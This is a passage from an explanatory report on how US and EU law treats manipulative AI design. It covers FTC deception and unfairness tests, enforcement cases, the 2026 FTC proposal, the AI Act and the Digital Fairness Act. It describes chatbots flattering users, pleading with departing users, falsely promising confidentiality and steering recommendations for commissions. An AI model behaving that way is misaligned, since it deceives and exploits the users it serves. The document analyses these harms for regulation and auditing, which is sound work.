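Once the records show whom a design serves, someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. One proposed standard comes from the law on fiduciaries, people such as doctors and lawyers who must act for the benefit of those who depend on them. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies should owe similar duties because they invite people's trust and collect sensitive information, while users can see little of what they do with it. These duties would be less strict than a doctor's. A company could still earn money from advertising, but it could not win people's trust and then use their information against them.

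Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021) proposes barring companies that people trust from designing tools or processing data in ways that conflict with those people's best interests.

The travel assistant that recommends the worse hotel for a higher commission would fail this test, even if every fact it gave was true. A labelled advertisement beside the answer could pass if it didn't affect the answer. WhatsApp's instruction about regulators would be hard to defend, because it kept a useful option from people who had few others. The GPT-4o launch is a less clear case. OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts because users seemed to like the model, and it withdrew the update within days, which looks more like carelessness than disloyalty.

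Lina Khan and David Pozen set out the main objections in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from practices that harm users. If a company earns its money from advertising and engagement, this conflict affects its whole business, and a general duty of loyalty may be too weak to remove it. Khan and Pozen also worried that the proposal would make dominant companies seem more trustworthy than they are and draw attention away from their market power.

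Balkin replied that directors must obey the law before they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would take priority. That seems to resolve the formal conflict, but it does less to answer the practical objection, because a court would still have to decide, feature by feature, which ways of making money were disloyal.

"Best interests" is also vague. A company might argue that another hour with its chatbot is good for a lonely user, and a regulator might disagree with both the company and the user. Varying the commission avoids that dispute, but engagement is harder to judge because a company may earn the same from every answer. The best available standard for engagement is the aim users stated beforehand.

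## Applying the US tests for deception and unfairness

US federal law imposes no general duty of loyalty on AI companies. The main tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" acts or practices in commerce. Deception and unfairness are separate tests, so a design that is either deceptive or unfair breaks the law. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so customers who want to sue a company have to rely on state consumer law or on ordinary claims such as negligence.

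### Deception

The FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception* has three elements:

1. A company makes a representation, leaves something out or follows a practice that is likely to mislead.
2. The person it is likely to mislead is a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product.

The FTC does not have to show that the company deceived any particular customer, as Free Press (2026), a media policy group, points out. It also does not have to prove injury, according to a legal outline published by ANA (2025), the US advertisers' association. The company's motive is irrelevant too, so an investigator does not have to resolve the philosophers' debate about whether manipulation must be intentional.

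If a company puts a green "verified" badge on every answer after confirming only that the answer contains a link, most people would understand the word "verified" in the same way. A green tick with no words is less clear. Sayyed (2026), a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, explains in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the FTC can rely on its own reading of an implied claim only when the claim is reasonably clear from the face of the representation. Otherwise, it needs outside evidence, such as a consumer survey.

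Suppose researchers show 500 people an answer with the tick and another 500 the same answer with a plain dot. In the first group, 150 people (30%) say the answer was checked, and in the second group 50 (10%) do. Some people assume that companies check everything, so the researchers subtract the second group's 10% from the first group's 30%. The remaining 20 percentage points are the effect of the tick.

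That is probably enough, because under the policy statement a practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. In a 1973 case against Firestone, the tyre maker, a federal appeals court wrote that it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception where an advertisement had misled 10% or 15% of buyers. If a company aims its product mainly at one group, the FTC judges the practice from that group's viewpoint, so a survey about a homework assistant should question teenagers.

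The FTC can usually presume that a claim about performance or safety is material. An auditor can also measure materiality. In the invented badge experiment described earlier, putting a badge on every answer raised acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 80%, which would be strong evidence that the badge affects what people do.

### Unfairness

According to an FTC guide for small businesses, reprinted as FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. The FTC adopted this test in 1980, and Congress later wrote it into the FTC Act.

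The unfairness test doesn't require a false statement, so it seems better suited to manipulation than the deception test. In its 1980 statement, the FTC said it would act against sellers who create or exploit an obstacle to consumers' free choice, which is close to the working definition of manipulation. But the FTC has to prove more for unfairness than for deception.

The travel assistant that ranks hotels by commission could meet all three conditions for unfairness. Suppose 40,000 customers each pay $25 more than an equally good hotel would have cost. Each loss is small, but together they come to $1 million, and a small harm to many people can count as substantial. Customers can't reasonably avoid a commission they don't know about. The company could argue that commissions pay for a free service, but it would also have to explain why it couldn't earn them with a fair ranking.

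The case against the curiosity hook, which kept people talking to a chatbot for a little over a minute longer, is much weaker. Lost time is hard to price, and under the FTC's 1980 statement, emotional and other subjective harms are not usually enough to show unfairness. Users can also close the app, though they may not notice that the hook is influencing them. The FTC would have a stronger case if it could show that the hook led people to buy a subscription or damaged their health.

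### Screens that cost people money

Five cases show how the tests work on real products. The table separates what a court decided from what a company agreed to.

| Company | Design or claim | Allegation | Legal ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Prime sign-up and cancellation screens | Enrolled people without their consent and made it hard to cancel | Unfairness, and a federal law on online subscriptions | A judge found one violation of the subscription law; Amazon settled the case for $2.5 billion in 2025 |
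| Epic Games | Purchase buttons in the game *Fortnite* | Charged players for purchases they did not intend | Unfairness | Settled; $245 million for refunds, order final in 2023 |
| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" | Never tested whether the chatbot matched a human lawyer | Deception | Settled; $193,000, order in January 2025 |
| Workado | A detector of AI-written text, advertised as 98% accurate | Had no adequate evidence for the figure | Deception | Settled; no payment, order in August 2025 |
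| Pieces Technologies | Software that summarises hospital records | Overstated how rarely it made severe errors | Texas consumer law | Settled in 2024; no payment, and Pieces denied wrongdoing |

When the FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, its complaint described checkout pages where the option to buy without joining Prime was harder to find than the option to join. To cancel, members had to go through a process with four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem.

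On 17 September 2025, a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act by collecting people's billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. This is the only court finding in any of the five cases. Amazon settled days into the jury trial that followed, without admitting wrongdoing, so the jury never decided whether the screens had tricked people or whether cancelling was too difficult. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds.

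The subscription law explains much of the FTC's success. It sets specific duties, such as disclosing the terms before taking billing details, and it allows civil penalties for a first violation, which Section 5 generally does not. The FTC still relies on it. According to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (October 2026), a law firm's newsletter, the agency joined Utah and Nevada on 2 October 2026 in suing a contact lens retailer over hidden fees and poorly disclosed ways to cancel a subscription. These claims are still allegations.

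In the Epic case, the FTC alleged that players could incur a charge by pressing a single button while trying to wake the game from sleep mode or preview an item. Epic also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. The unfairness test fits these facts well because the injury is a specific sum of money, and players can't avoid a charge they don't know they are about to incur. The FTC didn't need a theory of what went on in a player's mind to make these allegations.

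Neither case involved AI, but an assistant that starts a paid trial during a conversation would raise the same questions. An investigator would ask whether the assistant stated the price before the user agreed, and whether cancelling was as easy as joining.

### Claims of competence and accuracy

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had neither tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a lawyer's nor hired lawyers to check it. Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, but the FTC cited independent testing that found it was 53% accurate on general text, only slightly better than chance. The company had trained or tuned the detector's model on academic writing.

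Pieces Technologies told hospitals that its software made a severe error, such as inventing a fact about a patient, less than once in 100,000 summaries. Even if graders found no severe errors, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. A regulator can therefore ask how many summaries the company checked, and a much smaller number would show that the figure lacked support. In its settlement with the Texas attorney general, Pieces agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates such figures.

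These cases are comparatively easy because investigators can hold the company to a standard it set itself. Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so the FTC can win by showing that they lacked evidence. Sayyed, who criticizes the FTC's newer ideas, accepts that the traditional deception test applies "without modification" to claims that a system replaces a lawyer or detects weapons.

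All three companies settled, so none of these allegations was decided at trial. The settlements dealt mostly with what the companies said. A company can comply with such an order by deleting the 98% figure while keeping the confident tone, the professional-looking interface and the same unreliable model. The tone and interface can raise trust without any claim specific enough to be false.

### Emotional design

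Companion chatbots depend heavily on features of that kind. In January 2025, three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Luka, which makes the companion app Replika. They alleged that Luka's marketing misrepresented research on the app's benefits and used testimonials from people who did not exist. They also alleged that the app's design encouraged emotional dependence and included offers of paid upgrades at emotionally or sexually charged moments.

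The allegations about marketing resemble those against Workado, and an investigator can check them by reading the research and looking for the people in the testimonials. For the allegations about design, the FTC would have to identify what the chatbot's affection represents to a reasonable user, or show that dependence on the app is a substantial injury. The FTC does not have to act on such a request, and it had announced no case against Luka by the end of 2025.

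Emotional design is easier to challenge when it includes a false statement. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) describes a January 2026 report in which a researcher tested the five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI, a companion platform. All five said the conversation was confidential. In separate tests by the Consumer Federation of America, one chatbot wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." In November 2026, the company was trying to sell its app, its AI models and the contents of users' chats in a bankruptcy auction.

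A promise of confidentiality is a factual claim, and it is material because it affects what people disclose. The company's possible defence, that a character's lines are fiction and that its terms explain how it uses data, seems weak. Small print does not cure a prominent statement that contradicts it, and the FTC would consider how the promise appeared to someone looking for a therapist. The federation had joined 21 other organisations in a complaint about therapist chatbots in June 2025. Even if regulators stopped every false promise of confidentiality, a chatbot could still make users feel guilty about leaving.

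The FTC has begun collecting evidence on the harder questions. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, how they approve characters and how they make money from engagement. An auditor would want similar records. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study, without alleging that any company broke the law. A report could take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024.

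Families have sued under other laws. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. Her claims included negligence, defective product design and violations of Florida's consumer law. In May 2025, the judge let most of the case proceed. She allowed the product claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations.

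That distinction could help judge emotional design, because making a chatbot plead with departing users is a design choice even though the pleading consists of words. No higher court tested the distinction in this case. Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The settlements leave open whether the design caused any of the deaths.

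Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they alleged the company had marketed the platform as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". This allegation concerns a false impression of safety rather than emotional design, so it fits the deception test more easily.

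*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the company Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million. The court will decide whether to approve the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). The attorneys general have reserved the right to object.

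States can also sue AI companies, as Florida has done with OpenAI. An auditor who cites such a complaint should present its contents as allegations until a court rules on them, even if the case settles.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal

The FTC's AI cases so far have mostly concerned what companies said about their products. The agency's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed on 1 July 2026, would apply the deception test to how companies design the models themselves. It followed a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to address state laws that require changes to AI outputs. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the proposal.

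The law firm Steptoe argues that AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, and so represent, explicitly or implicitly, that the systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. The firm says consumers have learned to trust these systems with questions about health, money and relationships, and therefore reasonably expect accurate answers that serve their own objectives. On this reasoning, a company that deliberately steers outputs towards some other objective without telling consumers is likely to be deceiving them.

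The FTC's main example is political. A company might "abuse consumer trust" by secretly training a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what its developer considers historical injustices (quoted in Arnold & Porter, 2026). But the principle would also cover the travel assistant with the secret commission.

To show that people trust AI, the FTC cites one developer's finding that users accept outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. Ding and colleagues similarly found that people rarely checked citations. The developer's finding is good evidence of trust, but as Sayyed points out, it doesn't show what people believe about the aims of the system's training. They might expect a company to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

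The proposal is narrower than it first appears because it does not treat errors alone as violations. It would not cover a model that invents a court case because of the limits of the technology, but it could cover one that a company deliberately trained to favour certain cases. Michael Atleson had gone further in his 2023 *Luring Test* post, where he worried about steering that was "deliberately or not" harmful.

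A company can also change what consumers expect, but it would have to disclose persistently and prominently, not just in boilerplate, that the system puts certain objectives ahead of the user's request. A partial disclosure might not be enough. In October 2026, the FTC warned hospitals that an incomplete price disclosure can itself be deceptive, according to the Wiley newsletter. By the same logic, a travel assistant could still mislead people if it disclosed that it "may earn commissions" but not that commissions determined the ranking.

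The FTC does not appear to have finalized the proposal as of early December 2026. The Federal Register's entry, last updated at the end of August, lists it as a proposed statement with no effective date. Even a final version would only state how the FTC interprets Section 5, and the agency would still have to prove each case.

### Objections to the proposal

Comments came from groups that often disagree, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and R Street Institute (2026), a free-market think tank. Many objected on free speech grounds. Keith Fentonmiller argues in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the FTC ignored two Supreme Court decisions. One gave video games full First Amendment protection, although companies sell them for profit. In the other, *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. The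 ACLU (2026) likewise argues that building a model can involve protected editorial decisions.

The law on this point is unsettled. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Moody* whether training an AI model is expression, and Justice Barrett raised AI as an open question in her separate opinion. In Garcia's case, the judge wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. False advertising has never had the same protection as other speech, so the FTC's legal position is strong when a company lies about its product. Its position is weaker when it infers the lie from a slogan such as "Meet your thinking partner" and then objects to the political slant of the answers.

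According to Sayyed, the FTC's examples involve aims such as equity and avoiding disparate impact, while the agency exempts refusals for cybersecurity without explaining why consumers would expect them. An undisclosed refusal also keeps a user from getting what she asked for. Unless the FTC has evidence that users expect cybersecurity refusals but not steering toward aims like equity, the exemption looks like a preference about content.

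Other objections concern who decides what is accurate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) add in joint comments that no stage of building a model is purely factual, because developers make judgements throughout. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the NCLC disputes the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate.

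These objections are convincing for much of what people ask an assistant. For example, the question of whether to leave a marriage has no correct answer, so the FTC could not measure how far a company had pushed the model away from one. The objections are less convincing for questions about a drug dose or the cheapest flight on Tuesday, which do have correct answers. Sayyed proposes limiting the theory to facts that investigators can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named or followed a constraint the company had advertised.

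The FTC also claims that Section 5 can preempt (override) state laws that conflict with it. Its example was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which addressed discrimination by AI systems. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed the original rules.

Sayyed identifies a deeper problem with the preemption argument. If clear disclosure prevents deception, a company can adjust its system as a state requires, tell users that it has done so, and comply with both state and federal law. The FTC can't easily argue both that disclosure prevents deception and that the two laws conflict. Courts also give limited weight to an agency's opinion on preemption if that opinion has not gone through formal rulemaking.

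Fentonmiller's remaining complaint is that the FTC did not identify a single deceived consumer. It doesn't legally need one, but a proposal covering a whole industry should rest on better evidence than slogans and a news story. The FTC could order companies to hand over information, as it did with companion chatbots, and survey users about what they expect.

### A theory limited to commercial steering

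Most of these objections are weaker if the theory covers only steering that earns money for the company or its partners. The FTC's (2016) policy on disguised advertisements is a precedent, because the agency expressly restricted it to commercial speech. A paid recommendation is like a paid article, since readers trust both more when they mistake them for independent advice.

A commercial limit also removes most of the need to decide what is true. An investigator only needs to know whether changing the commission changes the hotel ranking, not which hotel is best. The table compares how the proposal and the narrower theory would probably treat seven practices.

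| Practice | The July proposal | Commercial steering only |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking hotels by a secret commission | Likely deceptive | Likely deceptive |
| A labelled advertisement beside an answer it does not affect | Allowed | Allowed |
| Secretly slanting factual answers for a political aim | Likely deceptive | Not covered |
| Refusing to help with a cyberattack | Exempt | Not covered |
| Inventing a fact because of the model's limits | Not a violation in itself | Not covered |
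| Flattery learned from users' ratings | Unclear | Depends on why the company used the ratings |
| A companion chatbot that pleads with a user to stay | Unclear | Depends on what users expect |

Flattery is difficult to classify because the proposal targets deliberate choices and exempts the limits of technology, and flattery involves both. OpenAI chose to add users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training but apparently did not want the sycophancy that followed. A case would be easier to decide if a company had discovered that flattery increased subscriptions and kept it for that reason. The record of the launch decision would then be the best evidence.

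Pleading is harder to fit into either theory. A company that uses a sad farewell to lengthen sessions is steering the user for money just after she has said she wants to leave. But deception requires a false impression, and someone who pays for an affectionate companion may expect it to protest when she goes. A survey might confirm that. The FTC could point to a specific falsehood, such as a promise of "one more thing" when the chatbot has nothing to add, but a company could quickly rewrite that line and keep the rest of the design.

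## Applying the EU tests for manipulation and unfair design

European Union law explicitly prohibits manipulation, so a regulator there could act against a chatbot that pleads with users not to leave, without having to find that any of its messages are false. But the regulator would have to show significant harm under the AI Act's ban, or an effect on people's decisions as consumers under consumer law, and both are hard to prove. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative design only on online platforms. In November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would fill some of these gaps.

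### The AI Act's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, both to companies that supply AI systems and to those that use them. An investigator has to prove four things:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
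3. The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A randomised experiment is good evidence for the third element, that people took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's sign-up experiment, the extra enrolments under the mild dark pattern were such decisions. But many cases that satisfy the first three elements would still fail the harm requirement.

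The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which do not bind courts, count physical, psychological and financial harm. They direct regulators to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One example is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which can lead to suicidal behaviour. In another, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and the guidelines don't treat the discomfort of quitting as significant harm.

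A curiosity hook that keeps someone talking for another 82 seconds is nowhere near this threshold. A regulator would have to show more serious harm, such as users losing sleep night after night or becoming unable to stop. The travel assistant that costs each customer $25 would probably fall below the threshold too. Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could try adding the customers' losses together, but the harms in the guidelines' examples are much more serious.

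Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. An investigator still has to prove distorted behaviour and significant harm, but does not have to identify a manipulative technique. A companion chatbot that exploited teenagers' inexperience could fall under this ban, but one that exploited lonely adults might not. The guidelines treat loneliness as something anyone may experience, not as a specific social situation, and leave such cases to Article 5(1)(a).

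### Lawful persuasion

The AI Act's preamble protects common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law. The guidelines also try to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. A persuader may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but has to be open about the system's aims, give accurate and relevant information, and leave people able to evaluate it and choose freely.

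An assistant that described a paid plan honestly and stated its price would pass easily, even if it were enthusiastic. It is harder to defend an assistant that waits to make the same true offer until a user has typed that she feels like a failure, because the company has chosen the moment when she is least able to evaluate the offer. The guidelines put more weight on openness than Klenk's indifference view does, so they would probably treat some influence as lawful if it is open but indifferent.

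### Behaviour that nobody intended

The word "purposefully" suggests that an investigator must find someone who meant to manipulate, but the phrase "objective, or the effect" suggests that intent isn't required. Under the preamble, nobody need have intended the significant harm, and the guidelines accept that a system can fall under the ban even if nobody intended it to manipulate. According to the guidelines, a model might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or during reinforcement learning because people rate the results highly.

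The flattering GPT-4o update seems to have been something like the second case. If the AI Act covered only objectives, a company could train a model to maximise approval or session length and then point out that no document contained an instruction to flatter or plead. Because the Act also covers effects, the regulator can test what the model does to users, and the company's ignorance of those effects does not settle whether it complied.

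Under the preamble, a regulator may be unable to assume that a company intended to distort behaviour if the cause lay outside the system and the company could not reasonably have foreseen or controlled it. The guidelines also suggest that a false answer that a model has made up is not necessarily a deceptive technique, particularly if the company has warned users and added safeguards.

Flattery is difficult to excuse on either ground. It comes from the model itself, and developers have known for years that training on people's approval can produce it. A company that discovered the problem and withdrew the model within days would be in a much better position than one that saw the effect on subscriptions and kept the model. Still, a defence lawyer could argue that "purposefully" must exclude some accidental manipulation, since otherwise the word would have no effect. The EU's Court of Justice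 would have to settle that, and the guidelines would not bind the court.

### Average and vulnerable consumers

A practice can breach the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 without causing significant harm. The directive covers any business that targets EU consumers, even if it is based elsewhere. Practices on its blacklist are always unfair. For any other practice, a regulator can show that it is misleading, that it is aggressive (through harassment, coercion or undue influence), or that it breaches a general clause. A practice breaches the general clause if the company fell short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect, and the practice was likely to materially distort their economic behaviour.

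The usual standard is the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about an Italian bank that sold loans and insurance together, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions.

The directive's preamble states that the average consumer test is not statistical. In the United States, a survey showing that an advertisement misled 15% of buyers can nearly decide a case. An EU regulator can use the same kind of survey, but a court still has to judge how a typical consumer would react.

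If a company aims a practice at a particular group, the test becomes how it affects the average member of that group. The same applies if the practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, provided the company could reasonably foresee this. Suppose a companion app's sad farewell has almost no effect on most users but keeps very lonely ones talking for an extra hour. The average user is barely affected, so the case depends on whether lonely users count as a vulnerable group. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive supports treating vulnerability as dependent on circumstances, and a company that tracks how each user responds could hardly claim it did not foresee the effect.

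Intent matters even less here than under the AI Act. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company had told a subscriber the wrong end date for his billing period. The Court of Justice held that one false answer to one customer could be a misleading practice, even if the mistake was unintentional. A company whose customer service chatbot invents a refund deadline would have trouble defending itself by saying that the model hallucinated.

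### Article 25 and ChatGPT

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms from designing or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It requires no proof of harm, but it has two large gaps. It excludes practices that the unfair-practices directive or data protection law already covers, and it applies only to online platforms, which store information for their users and spread it to the public.

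On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A search engine is not an online platform under the DSA, so the designation does not bring ChatGPT under Article 25. If part of the service made users' own chatbots or images public, that part might count as a platform, but private conversations would not.

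| DSA duty | Does it apply to a very large search engine? |
|---|---|
| Not to manipulate users through the interface (Article 25) | No, online platforms only |
| To label advertisements (Article 26) | No, online platforms only |
| To protect minors through the service's design (Article 28) | No, online platforms only |
| To assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Yes |
| To pay for a yearly independent audit (Article 37) | Yes |
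| To offer recommendations that do not use profiling (Article 38) | Yes, if it uses a recommender system |
| To keep a public archive of advertisements (Article 39) | Yes, if it shows advertisements |
| To give regulators and approved researchers access to data (Article 40) | Yes |

The risk duties are the most useful of these for judging manipulation. OpenAI has to assess foreseeable harm to minors, public health, consumer protection and users' physical and mental well-being, including harm from the design of its algorithms. It then has to take reasonable measures to reduce the risk, such as changing the design. A regulator could therefore ask whether OpenAI had tested each new model for sycophancy, and could treat a missing test as a failure to assess a known risk. But the regulator could not fine the company just for one manipulative reply, as it could if Article 25 applied.

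These extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, so around the end of December 2026 for ChatGPT. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. OpenAI may argue that the duties cover only answers for which ChatGPT searches the web. That boundary would be awkward for users, who may not notice whether an answer involved a search.

### The Digital Fairness Act

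The Commission's proposal of 11 November 2026 would close the gap for chatbots. Article 10(1) would forbid any business to design or run an online interface in a way "that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Because "likely to" refers to the probable effect on consumers, a regulator would not need a document showing that someone planned to manipulate them.

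The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the unfair-practices directive with a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. It keeps the directive's substance, including the general clause and the rules on misleading and aggressive practices. Any breach of the new digital rules would also count as unfair in itself.

According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the blacklist would have 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns. These entries are per se rules, which forbid a practice without requiring proof of effect or harm in the particular case. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists the ten from a draft that leaked two days before publication, so the final wording may differ. Five of the ten are easy to apply to conversation, and the right-hand column gives invented examples.

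| Dark pattern in the leaked draft | What it could look like in a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up | The assistant starts a subscription in one message but sends users elsewhere to cancel |
| Wrongly suggesting that there is no alternative | The travel assistant presents the hotel that pays it most as the only one available |
| Presenting refusal of an offer as the wrong choice | "I thought you cared about getting better", after a user declines a paid plan |
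| Constantly pressing consumers to change a choice they have made | Repeated pleas after the user has said goodbye |
| Sending notifications that falsely suggest someone has contacted the user | "Anna is waiting for your reply", when Anna is software |

The other five are hidden prices or renewal terms, false claims about stock or popularity, repeated scarcity warnings at checkout, preselected extras, and confusing double negatives.

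The last two rows of the table would probably lead to disputes. A single "one more thing" is not constant pressure, so a company could drop the repeated pleas and keep the curiosity hook. A user who knows that Anna is a chatbot may not think a person wrote Anna's messages. The general ban would still cover both designs, but the regulator would have to prove that they were likely to deceive or manipulate people.

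Article 10(3) would let the Commission extend the list without new legislation. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, since unfair practices also happen offline. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, there will probably be a dispute over whether the Commission may add outright bans on its own, because EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.

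For online platforms, the new Act and the DSA would each appear to give precedence to the other. According to Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) in *Digitalregeln*, the DSA would take precedence where the two overlap. But the unfair-practices directive takes precedence over Article 25 of the DSA, and the proposal would turn references to that directive into references to the new Act. Parliament and the Council should fix this before a company uses it as a defence. The problem wouldn't affect ChatGPT's private conversations, because Article 25 doesn't cover them.

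### Delaying a goodbye as a commercial practice

EU consumer law protects transactional decisions. The 2005 directive defines these as decisions about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right. The 2021 guidance treated continued use of a service as a transactional decision, although staying in a free app for another ten minutes does not obviously fit the directive's definition. Article 3(3) of the proposal would write the guidance's interpretation into law.

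A message that delays a goodbye would then affect a decision the law protects, even if the user never pays. The farewell experiments would be direct evidence of that effect, and the regulator would not have to show that the message led to a later purchase.

The definition would not make every such message unfair, since a reminder of the user's own plans could also make her stay. The regulator would still have to show that the reply manipulated or misled people, put undue pressure on them, or fell below professional diligence. In the invented experiment with a ten o'clock deadline, 250 more people per 1,000 stayed late, which would show that the hook changed a transactional decision. The regulator could cite the 150 of them who regretted it as evidence against the company's claim that people were glad to stay.

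The Commission has also included lost time in a monetary estimate of harm, which US regulators would find hard to do under the unfairness test. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of time lost. A court could not use this economy-wide estimate to value one user's lost time, but it weakens the argument that wasted time is not a harm.

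The proposal's new vulnerability test would keep age and credulity, replace infirmity with disability, and add any misfortune or other circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgment, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, says that exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to pressure, and that companies watch for such weaknesses.

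The new wording covers a recent bereavement better than an ordinary lonely evening. It might make some cases harder to prove than under the 2021 guidance, because a regulator would have to show how grave the circumstance was. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, had instead asked for a definition of the average consumer that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online. A regulator could then judge the hook by its effect on ordinary users who happen to be tired or sad.

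### Off switches for addictive design

Article 17 covers features such as autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) notes that this proposal and the EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children's safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The leaked draft also had provisions for chatbots that simulate personal relationships.

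Under the rule described in *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), users would have to be able to disable features "designed, or reasonably foreseen" to encourage compulsive use. A company would therefore have to offer the switch even if it hadn't meant to encourage such use but could have foreseen it. Test results showing that a farewell message doubled late-night use would make it easy to prove that the company could have foreseen the problem.

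A switch for autoplay is simple to build, but a curiosity hook is a pattern in a model's replies. The company would have to suppress it through instructions or training, then check that it no longer appears. An auditor could send the app 200 goodbye messages with the switch on and 200 with it off, and count the manipulative replies, much as De Freitas and colleagues did.

Domínguez de Olazábal objects that an off switch leaves it to users to turn the features off. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that users opt in. Respondents to such consultations aren't a representative sample of the public, but the default matters. If 5% of users changed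 the setting, and they responded to the hook like everyone else, the 250 extra people who stayed past ten would fall to about 238 with the hook on by default, and to about 13 with it off by default.

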